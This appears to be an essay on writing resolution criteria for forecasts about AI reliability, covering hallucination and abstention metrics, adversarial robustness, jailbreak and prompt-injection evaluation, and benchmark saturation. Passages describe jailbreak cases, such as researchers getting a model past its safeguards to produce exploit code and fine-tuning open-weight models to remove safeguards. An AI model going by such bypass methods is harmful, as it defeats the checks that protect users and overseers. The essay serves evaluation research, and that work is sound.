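On the easy test, the share of faulty questions may exceed the target error rate. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, because they are ambiguous or websites give conflicting answers. If an easy test had the same share of faulty questions, a model that answered every sound question correctly could still be marked wrong on 3% of the test. A model that reached 0.6% would have to match the answer key on most of the faulty questions too, which might be a sign that the answers were in its training data.

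Small error counts also make improvement hard to measure. On a test of 1,000 questions, a 0.6% error rate is six errors, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3%. Even if the earlier model's rate were known to be exactly 3%, the true improvement could be little more than twofold.

The resolution can also depend on which earlier model is the baseline. By AIgazine's figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking, making incorrect claims 1.5% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8% is 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's. A question that requires a 40% reduction would therefore resolve yes if the baseline is "the previous model" and no if it is GPT-5.

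Parity with a human appeals to anyone deciding whether to consult a person or a chatbot, and it allows for human mistakes. But it requires a measured human error rate, which few tests provide. SimpleQA comes close to providing one. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions after two others had agreed on the answers, and the third person's answers matched 94.4% of the time. Of the 5.6% that didn't match, half came from faulty questions and half, 2.8% of the total, came from the person's own errors or from grading mistakes.

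Using 2.8% as the human standard would bias the comparison against the models. The people could look things up, while OpenAI tested its models without browsing. OpenAI also removed every question on which the first two people disagreed and favoured questions that its models got wrong, so the test consists largely of questions that people with a search engine can answer and that language models found difficult. Without a search engine, most people would know few of the answers, but they would probably say so. A parity question therefore has to specify who the human is, what tools and how much time that person has, and how to treat "I don't know".

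### Counting the answers a model doesn't give

Abstention complicates every numerical standard, because a model can reduce its errors by answering less. The same SimpleQA results give three different error rates, depending on what the wrong answers are divided by:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% | 2.9-fold |
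| Questions the model attempted | 76% | 54% | 1.4-fold |
| Questions the model didn't get right | 99% | 33% | 3.0-fold |

Errors per question show how often a user will get a false answer. Errors per attempt show how far to trust an answer when the model gives one, and by that measure the newer model is still wrong more often than right. A forecasting question worded as "half the hallucination rate" would resolve yes on the first and third measures and no on the second.

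The criteria must also define abstention. On SimpleQA, a reply that gives no answer, or suggests searching the web, counts as "not attempted". If the question asks for a footballer, a reply that names the right one and then adds a wrong one counts as incorrect, however much it hedges. A different grader might give credit for the hedging.

The second half of OpenAI's paper argues that models guess because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that never hallucinates and says when it is unsure would therefore score lower than a similar model that guesses whenever it is unsure. The researchers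 examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises a model's expected score when its search fails.

The researchers propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions of ordinary tests. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

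p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% carries a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a comparison. With no penalty, o4-mini beats the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA by 24% to 22%. The newer model moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one.

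*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, applies this kind of scoring to 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, the same denominator as in the last row of the table.

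Readers can easily misunderstand this rate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% but was also the most accurate model in the same tests. When Gemini 3 Flash didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time instead of saying so. A model that got 60% of questions right and 36% wrong, and abstained on the other 4%, would have a hallucination rate of 90%.

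Models can also rank differently on different measures of the same test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on both the index and accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but ranked far below the top for accuracy. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score for right minus wrong is slightly lower, but it would score higher than Mythos 5 if each wrong answer subtracted somewhat less than 1 point.

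### Five abstentions for every error

The Manifold market *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model...* resolves yes if the company releases a frontier model that, on SimpleQA, declines to answer at least five times as often as it answers incorrectly. The model can't use the internet or a database of facts. The market's creator will rely mainly on OpenAI's own results, but will accept other testers' results if OpenAI stops using SimpleQA. When the market opened, GPT-5-thinking declined to answer once for every eight errors, and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about twice for every error.

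These criteria are more precise than most, since they name the company, the test and the number and exclude search. But the ratio ignores right answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstentions per error | Meets 5:1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 2 | No |
| Hypothetical A | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.25 | No |
| Hypothetical B | 28% | 12% | 60% | 5 | Yes |
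| Hypothetical C | 0% | 16% | 84% | 5.25 | Yes |

Model A would be far more useful than anything OpenAI had when the market opened, and it makes a third as many errors as Model B, but it doesn't meet the ratio. Model C meets it despite never being right and being wrong on 16% of questions. The ratio measures what a model does when it doesn't know something, which is a reasonable thing to forecast, but not how often a user will get a false answer.

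The creator anticipated part of this problem by excluding any result that "seems obviously rigged", such as a model declining every question or getting everything right. The clause would probably exclude C as "something similar", though the creator would have to decide. It wouldn't exclude B, whose results look like those of an honest but cautious system, and it doesn't help A. Excluding perfect scores is sensible if the model memorised the answers, but it also means that a model with no errors can't lead to a yes resolution. A writer interested in reliable answers could instead require at least 80% right and at most 5% wrong, which A would pass and B and C would fail.

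The Manifold market had only five traders and closes on December 31, 2026. Its probability was 51% in December 2025 and 59% in April 2026. One trader, an automated account, bought at 51% because gpt-5-thinking-mini was already near 2:1 and OpenAI had published a new explanation of why models hallucinate. The trader named the word "frontier" as the main risk, since a small specialised model might not qualify.

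Later tests by Artificial Analysis make a yes look less likely than those prices implied. Ignoring partial answers, a 5:1 ratio of abstentions to errors corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 17%, because the rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that are errors, here one in six. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra that September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered more questions correctly, by 4 percentage points, so the drop didn't come merely from answering less. But a rate of 51% means only about one abstention per error. Astra's ratio could differ on SimpleQA, which is a different test. The hallucination section of Astra's system card gives no SimpleQA result, so the creator may have to rely on another tester.

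Google's models are already well past the equivalent of 5:1. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, or about 24 abstentions per error, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%, or about 8. Carbon also has the highest score for right minus wrong answers, so its low rate isn't just due to refusing to answer. Neither model can make the market resolve yes, because the market covers only OpenAI.

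## Failures that someone is trying to cause

If a chatbot answers 3,000 random questions without a failure, it seldom fails on ordinary questions of that kind, but someone may still be able to make it misbehave. Suppose one prompt in a million gets it to explain how to make a poison. A random test of 3,000 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. But someone who wants the recipe can try variations, learn from each refusal and post a successful prompt online for thousands of others to copy. The failure rate in actual use could then rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed.

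Testers can estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting for one to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across far more queries. This is more informative than finding no failures in a small test, but an attacker's queries may be very different from the test queries.

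A very high average level of performance doesn't rule out such failures either. The program KataGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. In 2022, researchers trained a second program purely to beat it, and found a weakness that KataGo's results against ordinary opponents would not have revealed. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the second program won 97% of their games after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

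### Robust accuracy

For image classifiers, researchers have a precise measure of resistance to attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within set limits. Let f be the classifier, x a test image, y its correct label and C(x) the set of altered versions that the attacker may use. Then:

robust accuracy = share of test images for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in C(x)

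A common choice of C(x) lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the classifier mislabels even one permitted version of an image, that image counts as a failure.

Nobody can check every version of an image. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take 17 levels, there are about 10^3,780 versions. Researchers instead use an attack, a program that searches for a version the classifier gets wrong. If the attack finds one, the image is certainly a failure, but if it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have been too weak. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

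Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack fools it on 300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A year later, a better attack fools it on another 250, and the figure drops to 35%. The classifier has not changed, and its true robust accuracy was never above 35%. A question with a 50% threshold would have wrongly resolved yes in the first year.

A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted alteration changes the classifier's answer on a given image. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, show how attacks and certificates bound a model's robustness from opposite sides. In terms of accuracy:

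certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

With a 50% threshold, a certified accuracy of 50% proves the answer is yes, and an attack that pushes accuracy below 50% proves it is no. If the certified figure is 30% and the best attack leaves 60%, the answer is unknown, and the criteria have to state which figure to use. Schwinn and colleagues report that the gap between the two figures is often large, and that most certification methods either don't scale to large datasets or need much more computing.

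The result also depends on the limits placed on the attacker. FAR.AI cites DensePure, a leading certified method in 2022, which scored 77.8% on a standard collection of photographs when the permitted alterations were tiny. When the alterations could be three times as large, though still invisible to people, it scored 54.6%, which is lower than the 62% that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, scored on the unaltered photographs. Real attackers can also rotate an image or put a sticker on an object, and a limit on pixel changes doesn't cover these attacks.

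Early tests tend to overstate how well a defence works. Schwinn and colleagues note that later tests broke most of the new defences of the past decade, often with standard attacks that already existed when the developers published. In KataGo's case, the first attacking program won 99% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but lost once KataGo searched just 32 positions. An observer could have concluded that a little searching fixed the weakness, but a later attacker won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions. A question about a new defence should therefore resolve only after people other than its developers have attacked it.

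### Why language models are harder to score

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers had an easier task with image classifiers than with language models. They could measure how much an image had been altered and check whether the label was wrong, but they have no agreed equivalent of either check for jailbreaks.

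The first difficulty is that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers used to search a model's replies for set phrases, and now usually ask another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues list several ways such judges go wrong. Many treat any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A strong attack can fool the judge along with the model. And if a developer's filter works much like the judge, it removes the replies the judge would have flagged, so the system gets a near-perfect score while harmful replies that both miss go uncounted. People without expertise struggle too, because they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

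The second difficulty is that there is no natural limit on the prompts an attacker can use. In image classification, an altered photograph of a cat has to remain recognisable as a cat for the classifier's error to count as a failure. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so researchers usually let attackers write anything. They still have to exclude trivial cases, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied.

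Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. An image classifier can't simply avoid the label "guacamole", which is wrong for a cat but right for guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. A resolver therefore can't always find the failure by reading one reply at a time, though prevention may still be possible.

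Schwinn and colleagues add that many benchmarks combine unrelated harms in one score. Some count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models score badly even when nobody attacks them. The researchers recommend testing each type of harm separately. This also suits forecasting, because "gives detailed help with making a nerve agent" is much easier to judge than "produces harmful content".

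A low success rate may also reflect a weak attack. Automated attacks break almost any undefended image classifier. But in early 2025, both groups of researchers reported that people were still better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks in language models, and that some automated attacks often failed even against undefended models. A question writer can guard against this by requiring that the attack used for resolution succeed against a comparable model without the defence.

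Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking because the attacker often wants the assistant to take a definite action, such as sending an email without permission. A tester can check whether the assistant sent the email. It is harder to build a realistic test environment, with an inbox, files and other tools, and the attacker can still hide almost any text in that environment.

### What the criteria have to specify

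Rando and colleagues concluded that developers had made typical attacks harder but had "barely improved" resistance to the worst ones. Tests in 2026 showed progress at some companies. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave discusses a test in which FAR.AI ran roughly 1,500 attacks against four leading proprietary models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole area of harm, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each cost less than $300 to find. But FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a refusal and tries again, and Gleave presents the test as a minimum standard. The test can therefore resolve a question about whether Fable 5 will pass it, but not one about whether a determined attacker can jailbreak Fable 5.

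A threat model is a description of who is attacking and with what access, effort and goal. A forecast question needs a threat model, a definition of success, and some evidence that people looked for failures.

| Detail | Choices that can change the outcome |
|---|---|
| Access | The public website, or a copy of the model and the design of its defences |
| Effort | An afternoon with a free account, or months of work by specialists |
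| Time | The week of release, or a year later |
| Goal | Any forbidden reply, or help with a particular crime |
| Harm | Information that other tools already give, or help available nowhere else |
| Repeatability | A single success, or a technique that works on most requests |
| Searchers | The developer's own staff, hired testers, or anyone who wants a reward |

Security researchers prefer to assume that the attacker knows how the defences work, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. This assumption gives the strictest test. For a question about what members of the public can do to a chatbot, the question writer could reasonably assume that the attacker knows less.

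Rando and colleagues note that companies often block a new attack soon after someone reports it, so the criteria should specify whether a jailbreak still counts after the developer has blocked it.

Resolution criteria need a numeric threshold for repeatability. In May 2025, Anthropic described the most worrying universal jailbreaks as those that extract detailed, accurate answers to the majority of questions in an area. FAR.AI requires answers to at least 75% of questions. A technique that gets such answers to 60% of questions meets Anthropic's description but not FAR.AI's threshold.

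A model that refuses every request withstands every jailbreak, so the criteria also need a limit on refusals of legitimate requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Fable 5's safeguards catch a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests caught are harmless. A forecast question about Fable 5 should specify whether an answer from Opus counts as Fable's.

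### One jailbreak and two resolutions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly, so it cut off everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

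Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the method a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

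Suppose forecasters had answered two questions on launch day:

- Will anyone jailbreak Fable 5 by June 30?
- Will anyone find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30?

The first would have resolved yes, because the Amazon researchers got the model to do something its safeguards were supposed to block, even if Anthropic blocked it only as a precaution. The second would have resolved no, because Anthropic reported on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A forecaster could have given 95% to the first and 5% to the second without contradiction, and would have done well on both.

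A question about a *harmful* jailbreak would have been much harder to settle. Anthropic classified the finding as minor because every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, but the government considered it serious enough for export controls. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling it minor, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so a resolver would have had to rely largely on the company's account.

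The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Whether that counts as a fix depends on how many times an attacker can try. If a technique works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 300 tries raise that to 95%. Monitoring might stop the attacker first. Anthropic says the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, so they may not matter under criteria that require real harm.

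After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, whatever its other qualities. The Amazon technique would probably rate 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

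A scale like this could supply the threshold for a forecast question, but it compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, and those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same behaviour today rates 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A question asking whether Fable's successors will go a year without a jailbreak rated 3 or higher could therefore resolve yes because other tools had improved, even if the safeguards had not. Comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date would prevent this.

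### Carlini's open-weight question

Carlini's list of forecasts includes one about open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The copy of the question titled *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* also covers prompt injection. A system "reliably withstands" attack if no research papers show how to break it, people generally agree that breaking it is hard, and it has been out for a while. It doesn't have to be perfect, because Carlini's standard is software such as Linux, Chrome and Word, which he thinks reliably withstands attacks today.

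In September 2025, the market gave a 22% chance that such a system would exist by the start of 2026, 51% by the start of 2027 and 83% by the start of 2030. The market had only seven traders, so these prices are weak evidence of what experts expected.

The evidence since then points to a no for the first two dates. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cisco, tested eight open-weight models in November 2025 and found all of them vulnerable, both to single messages and to attacks spread over a conversation. It is the kind of paper that Carlini's criteria for a yes rule out. In 2026, attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer open-weight model, at least 98% of the time in tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A published jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did far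 better in FAR.AI's test, but they couldn't make the question resolve yes because they aren't open-weight.

The standard is harder to meet for open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can get around its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). Users can also run the model without any separate filter the developer supplies. Carlini defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get a model to do something it wasn't supposed to do. If that includes fine-tuning, the standard is much harder to meet. Rando and colleagues observe that anyone who has a model's parameters can edit them, so the most a developer can hope for is that the edits don't produce anything useful to an attacker.

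The condition about research papers also has a weakness, since a model may have no published attacks simply because nobody tried to break it. Requiring general agreement helps only if people base their opinions on serious attempts. "Out for a while" gives researchers time to try, but it conflicts with "state of the art" because a newer model may have overtaken this one by the time they finish. The writer could fix this by requiring the model to be state of the art on its release date.

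The comparison with ordinary software has also become less stable. FAR.AI similarly wrote in 2023 that most attackers couldn't break into a major operating system, but that exploiting a machine-learning system was often alarmingly easy. By 2026, AI was changing how hard ordinary software is to attack. That April, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a prediction by the security specialist Thomas Ptacek that coding agents would "drastically alter" the finding and exploiting of software flaws within months. If ordinary software becomes easier to break, an AI system could match it without becoming any more secure. Resolution criteria could avoid this problem by comparing AI systems with ordinary software as it was in November 2024, when Carlini wrote "today".

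### "Cannot be exploited" and "will not be exploited"

FAR.AI's 2023 article deliberately uses a weak definition, under which adversarial robustness is solved if "systems cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". The problem would still count as solved if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade. It would also count as solved if they could divert most of a system's resources for a time, as long as they did no permanent damage and eventually ran out of ways to do it. The Amazon jailbreak would be irrelevant unless it could lead to a catastrophe.

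FAR.AI gave these probabilities:

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The figures imply that if the problem is still unsolved when such AI arrives, there is a 56% chance (45 ÷ 80) that someone will solve it later. They are a useful summary of the researchers' views but are hard to score, because the article sets no calendar dates, the arrival of transformative AI would need its own criteria, and no resolver can confirm "never".

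One objection to the definition is that a system can go unexploited because nobody tries. An AI that had taken over the world would also meet the definition, since nobody would be left to exploit it. FAR.AI evidently meant something stronger, because under "never solved" it describes a world in which rival powers don't attack each other's vulnerable AI systems for fear of retaliation. That world might go decades without a catastrophic attack, but FAR.AI still counts the problem as unsolved.

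A resolver who looks only for catastrophes can't tell secure systems from insecure ones that no capable attacker has tried to break. The practical evidence of how a system would hold up against such an attacker is a record of serious attempts. FAR.AI suggests that every defence either has been broken or hasn't yet attracted a concerted effort to break it.

Cryptography provides an example of a convincing record of resisting attack and of how long one can take to build. FAR.AI contrasts two encryption standards, DES and AES. Researchers broke DES in 1999, 24 years after its introduction, largely because its keys were too short. AES, adopted in 2001, has survived intense scrutiny ever since. Both standards would have met a criterion that required ten years without a successful attack. Adding a requirement based on how much computing power a future attacker might have could have caught the weakness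 in DES.

### Writing the search into the question

Resolution criteria can require someone to look for failures. For example, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2026, an AI could reliably tell from video whether a chess player had broken the touch-move rule, which obliges players to move a piece they have touched. The forecast resolves yes only if the public or red teamers (people who deliberately look for failures) have had "ample opportunity" to find videos of real games that the system misjudges. The system must also be about as reliable as a careful human who knows the rules, and miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations.

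Under these terms, the question can't resolve yes just because no failures are known. An impressive demonstration isn't enough either if the company lets nobody else test the system. The restriction to real games also rules out doctored videos, which limits the attacker much as a cap on pixel changes does for images.

"Ample opportunity" is still vague. A writer could replace it with three months of public access, a reward for each verified failure and a published count of the attempts. The 1% limit needs a denominator. Suppose searchers check 10,000 blatant violations and submit the 50 that the system missed. Every submitted video shows a failure, but the miss rate is 0.5%. If the searchers concentrated on bad lighting and awkward camera angles, that 0.5% isn't the miss rate for ordinary games either. The criteria could check the 1% limit on a random sample of games, and use the search to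 look for kinds of violation that the system misses nearly every time.

Attackers can also provoke hallucinations, so the writer of a question about ordinary reliability has to state whether those hallucinations count. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that hallucinations would be roughly fixed by the end of 2028. Under their terms, the forecast can resolve yes even if experts can still trigger hallucinations with specially crafted inputs, as long as most everyday users can't.

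## Benchmarks as the deciding measure

A resolver with 15 minutes can't spend a month attacking a chatbot or check thousands of its answers. Question writers therefore often turn to a benchmark, such as SimpleQA, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers run well-known benchmarks on most of their new models and publish the results, so the resolver only has to look up a dated public score. But the writer has to pick the benchmark long before the question comes due, and a test that separates good models from bad ones today may not do so in three years.

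### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best result any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions up to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth benchmark measured robust accuracy (the share of images a classifier still labels correctly when they have been altered to fool it) on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, which came to about $20 per participant per year.

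| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Robustness was the only benchmark where the result was below the forecast, and the record had not changed since the forecasts were made. On RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against adversarial examples, the 66.6% record comes from a paper from March 2021, five months before the forecasts.

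*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports June 2023 results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had again far underestimated the MMLU result, while the Metaculus community forecast both well. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus forecasters about the best score at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. RobustBench's entries imply robust accuracy of about 70.7% in June 2023 and 73.7% in June 2024 and June 2025. Defences gained about seven points of robust accuracy in roughly the period in which the best MATH score rose from 7% to 95%.

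The questions were easy to score because their rules covered most of what a resolver would need. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* quotes the rules for MMLU. The answer is the highest score by an eligible model, which excludes models trained specifically on MMLU data. The developer doesn't have to release the model, but somebody must report the score in a paper or through a company's official channel. Resolvers use a named leaderboard to settle doubtful cases. Because the answers were numbers, nobody had to agree on what score would count as "solved".

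The rule about training data lowered the 2023 answer by about ten points. The paper with the 69.6% MATH result also described a method that scored close to 80%, but Steinhardt disqualified that score because the method had used forbidden data.

### What a robustness score leaves out

Even a score of 95% on the CIFAR-10 question would not have shown that adversarial examples were solved, because it would have covered only one kind of attack, small changes to pixel values, on one set of small images. Results on similar images can be much worse. RobustBench lists results for the same design and training method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. Of the images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack, about 76% are still labeled correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, but only 57% on CIFAR-100.

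The score is also only an upper bound, since a better attack can lower it. RobustBench therefore publishes both a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the lowest accuracy that anyone has reliably measured for it. A question can resolve differently depending on which figure it uses. One defence from a 2021 conference scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, above the 70.4% that forecasters expected for June 2022, but a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 64.2%. If Steinhardt had used the AutoAttack figure, robustness would have seemed to progress slightly faster than expected.

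A paper's own claim is even less reliable. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to existing defences and reports a record robust accuracy of 72.08% on CIFAR-10, up from 71.07%. Under a stronger attack, the modified classifier scored 68.94%, below the figure for the classifier it was supposed to improve. A better classifier with the same addition scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under the stronger attack. A question about whether robust accuracy would pass 75% by June 2025 would therefore resolve yes on the first figure and no on the second. RobustBench's maintainers say in their answers to common questions that it is unclear which methods really improve robustness and which only defeat particular attacks.

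### Rules about dates

Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, and the result came out on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted for the forecast. If Google had published it a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7%, and forecasters who had said 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic instead of far too pessimistic. Steinhardt's 2023 review mistakenly places Minerva in July 2022, and a resolver who relied on that date would have excluded the result.

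Benchmark scores often jump like this, because one new model can replace the record overnight. Asking about several dates, as Steinhardt did, limits the effect of a short delay, since Minerva would still have counted for 2023. Asking when a score will first pass 50% also helps, because a one-day delay then changes the answer by one day instead of 43 percentage points.

The criteria also have to state whether the test, the publication of its result, or both must happen by the deadline. A company can run a test months before it announces the result. One participant in the Hypermind contest had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason. The MMLU rules refer to the highest performance "achieved" by June 30 and require a published report, but they don't specify whether the report must also appear by June 30. If a company tested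 a model on June 28 and published the score on July 5, two careful resolvers could disagree about whether the score counts.

Academic papers raise a similar problem, because researchers usually post them online before presenting them at a conference. The CIFAR-10 records for June 2023 and June 2024 both come from papers that were posted earlier in the year but presented at a conference in July. A resolver who counted only papers already published at a conference would have put robust accuracy at 66.1% instead of 70.7% in 2023, and at 71.1% instead of 73.7% in 2024.

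A question can set separate dates for closing forecasts and resolving the answer. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) stopped taking forecasts in early November and left resolution until the organisers had announced the winners. It also specified which leaderboard column the resolver should read, which would have prevented the confusion over RobustBench's two figures. A question based on any test of resistance to attack also needs a rule on whether a correction published after the deadline changes the answer. Waiting six months for stronger attacks would give a better estimate of robustness, but it would also delay the answer for forecasters.

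### Factual tests that wore out

Tests of factual accuracy don't stay useful for long. In October 2024, OpenAI described two older ones, TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), as saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too high to show which was better. It introduced SimpleQA as a harder replacement, with 4,326 short questions whose answers shouldn't change over time. Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in 2025 and was already dropping the test's easiest questions in October 2026.

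A forecast question written on any of these tests would have run into trouble:

| Test named in the question | What happened to the test | Consequence for the question |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA or Natural Questions | Top models reached the ceiling | A yes says little about harder facts |
| SimpleQA | The hallucination section of GPT-6 Astra's system card gives no score on it | The resolver needs another tester |
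| AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis removed easy questions | The resolver has to know which version counts |

Benchmark saturation makes it hard to write criteria for whether hallucinations are solved. If the criteria name an old test, the question may resolve yes while models still invent facts that the test doesn't cover. If they refer to "the leading factuality benchmark", the question may never resolve yes, because researchers build new benchmarks from what current models get wrong, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA. Naming a test and a version is still the better choice, provided the question's title is no broader than what the test measures. OpenAI says SimpleQA covers only short questions with one verifiable answer, and that nobody yet knows how well such scores predict accuracy in long replies.

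A new version can change some scores and leave others alone. Suppose a model answers 6,000 questions and gets 3,600 right and 1,200 wrong, with 1,200 abstentions. The tester then drops 1,000 easy questions, all of which the model had answered correctly:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 52% |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 28 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 50% |

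The model hasn't changed, but a question with a threshold of 55% correct answers would resolve yes on the old version of the benchmark and no on the new one. The change would not affect a question about the last measure.

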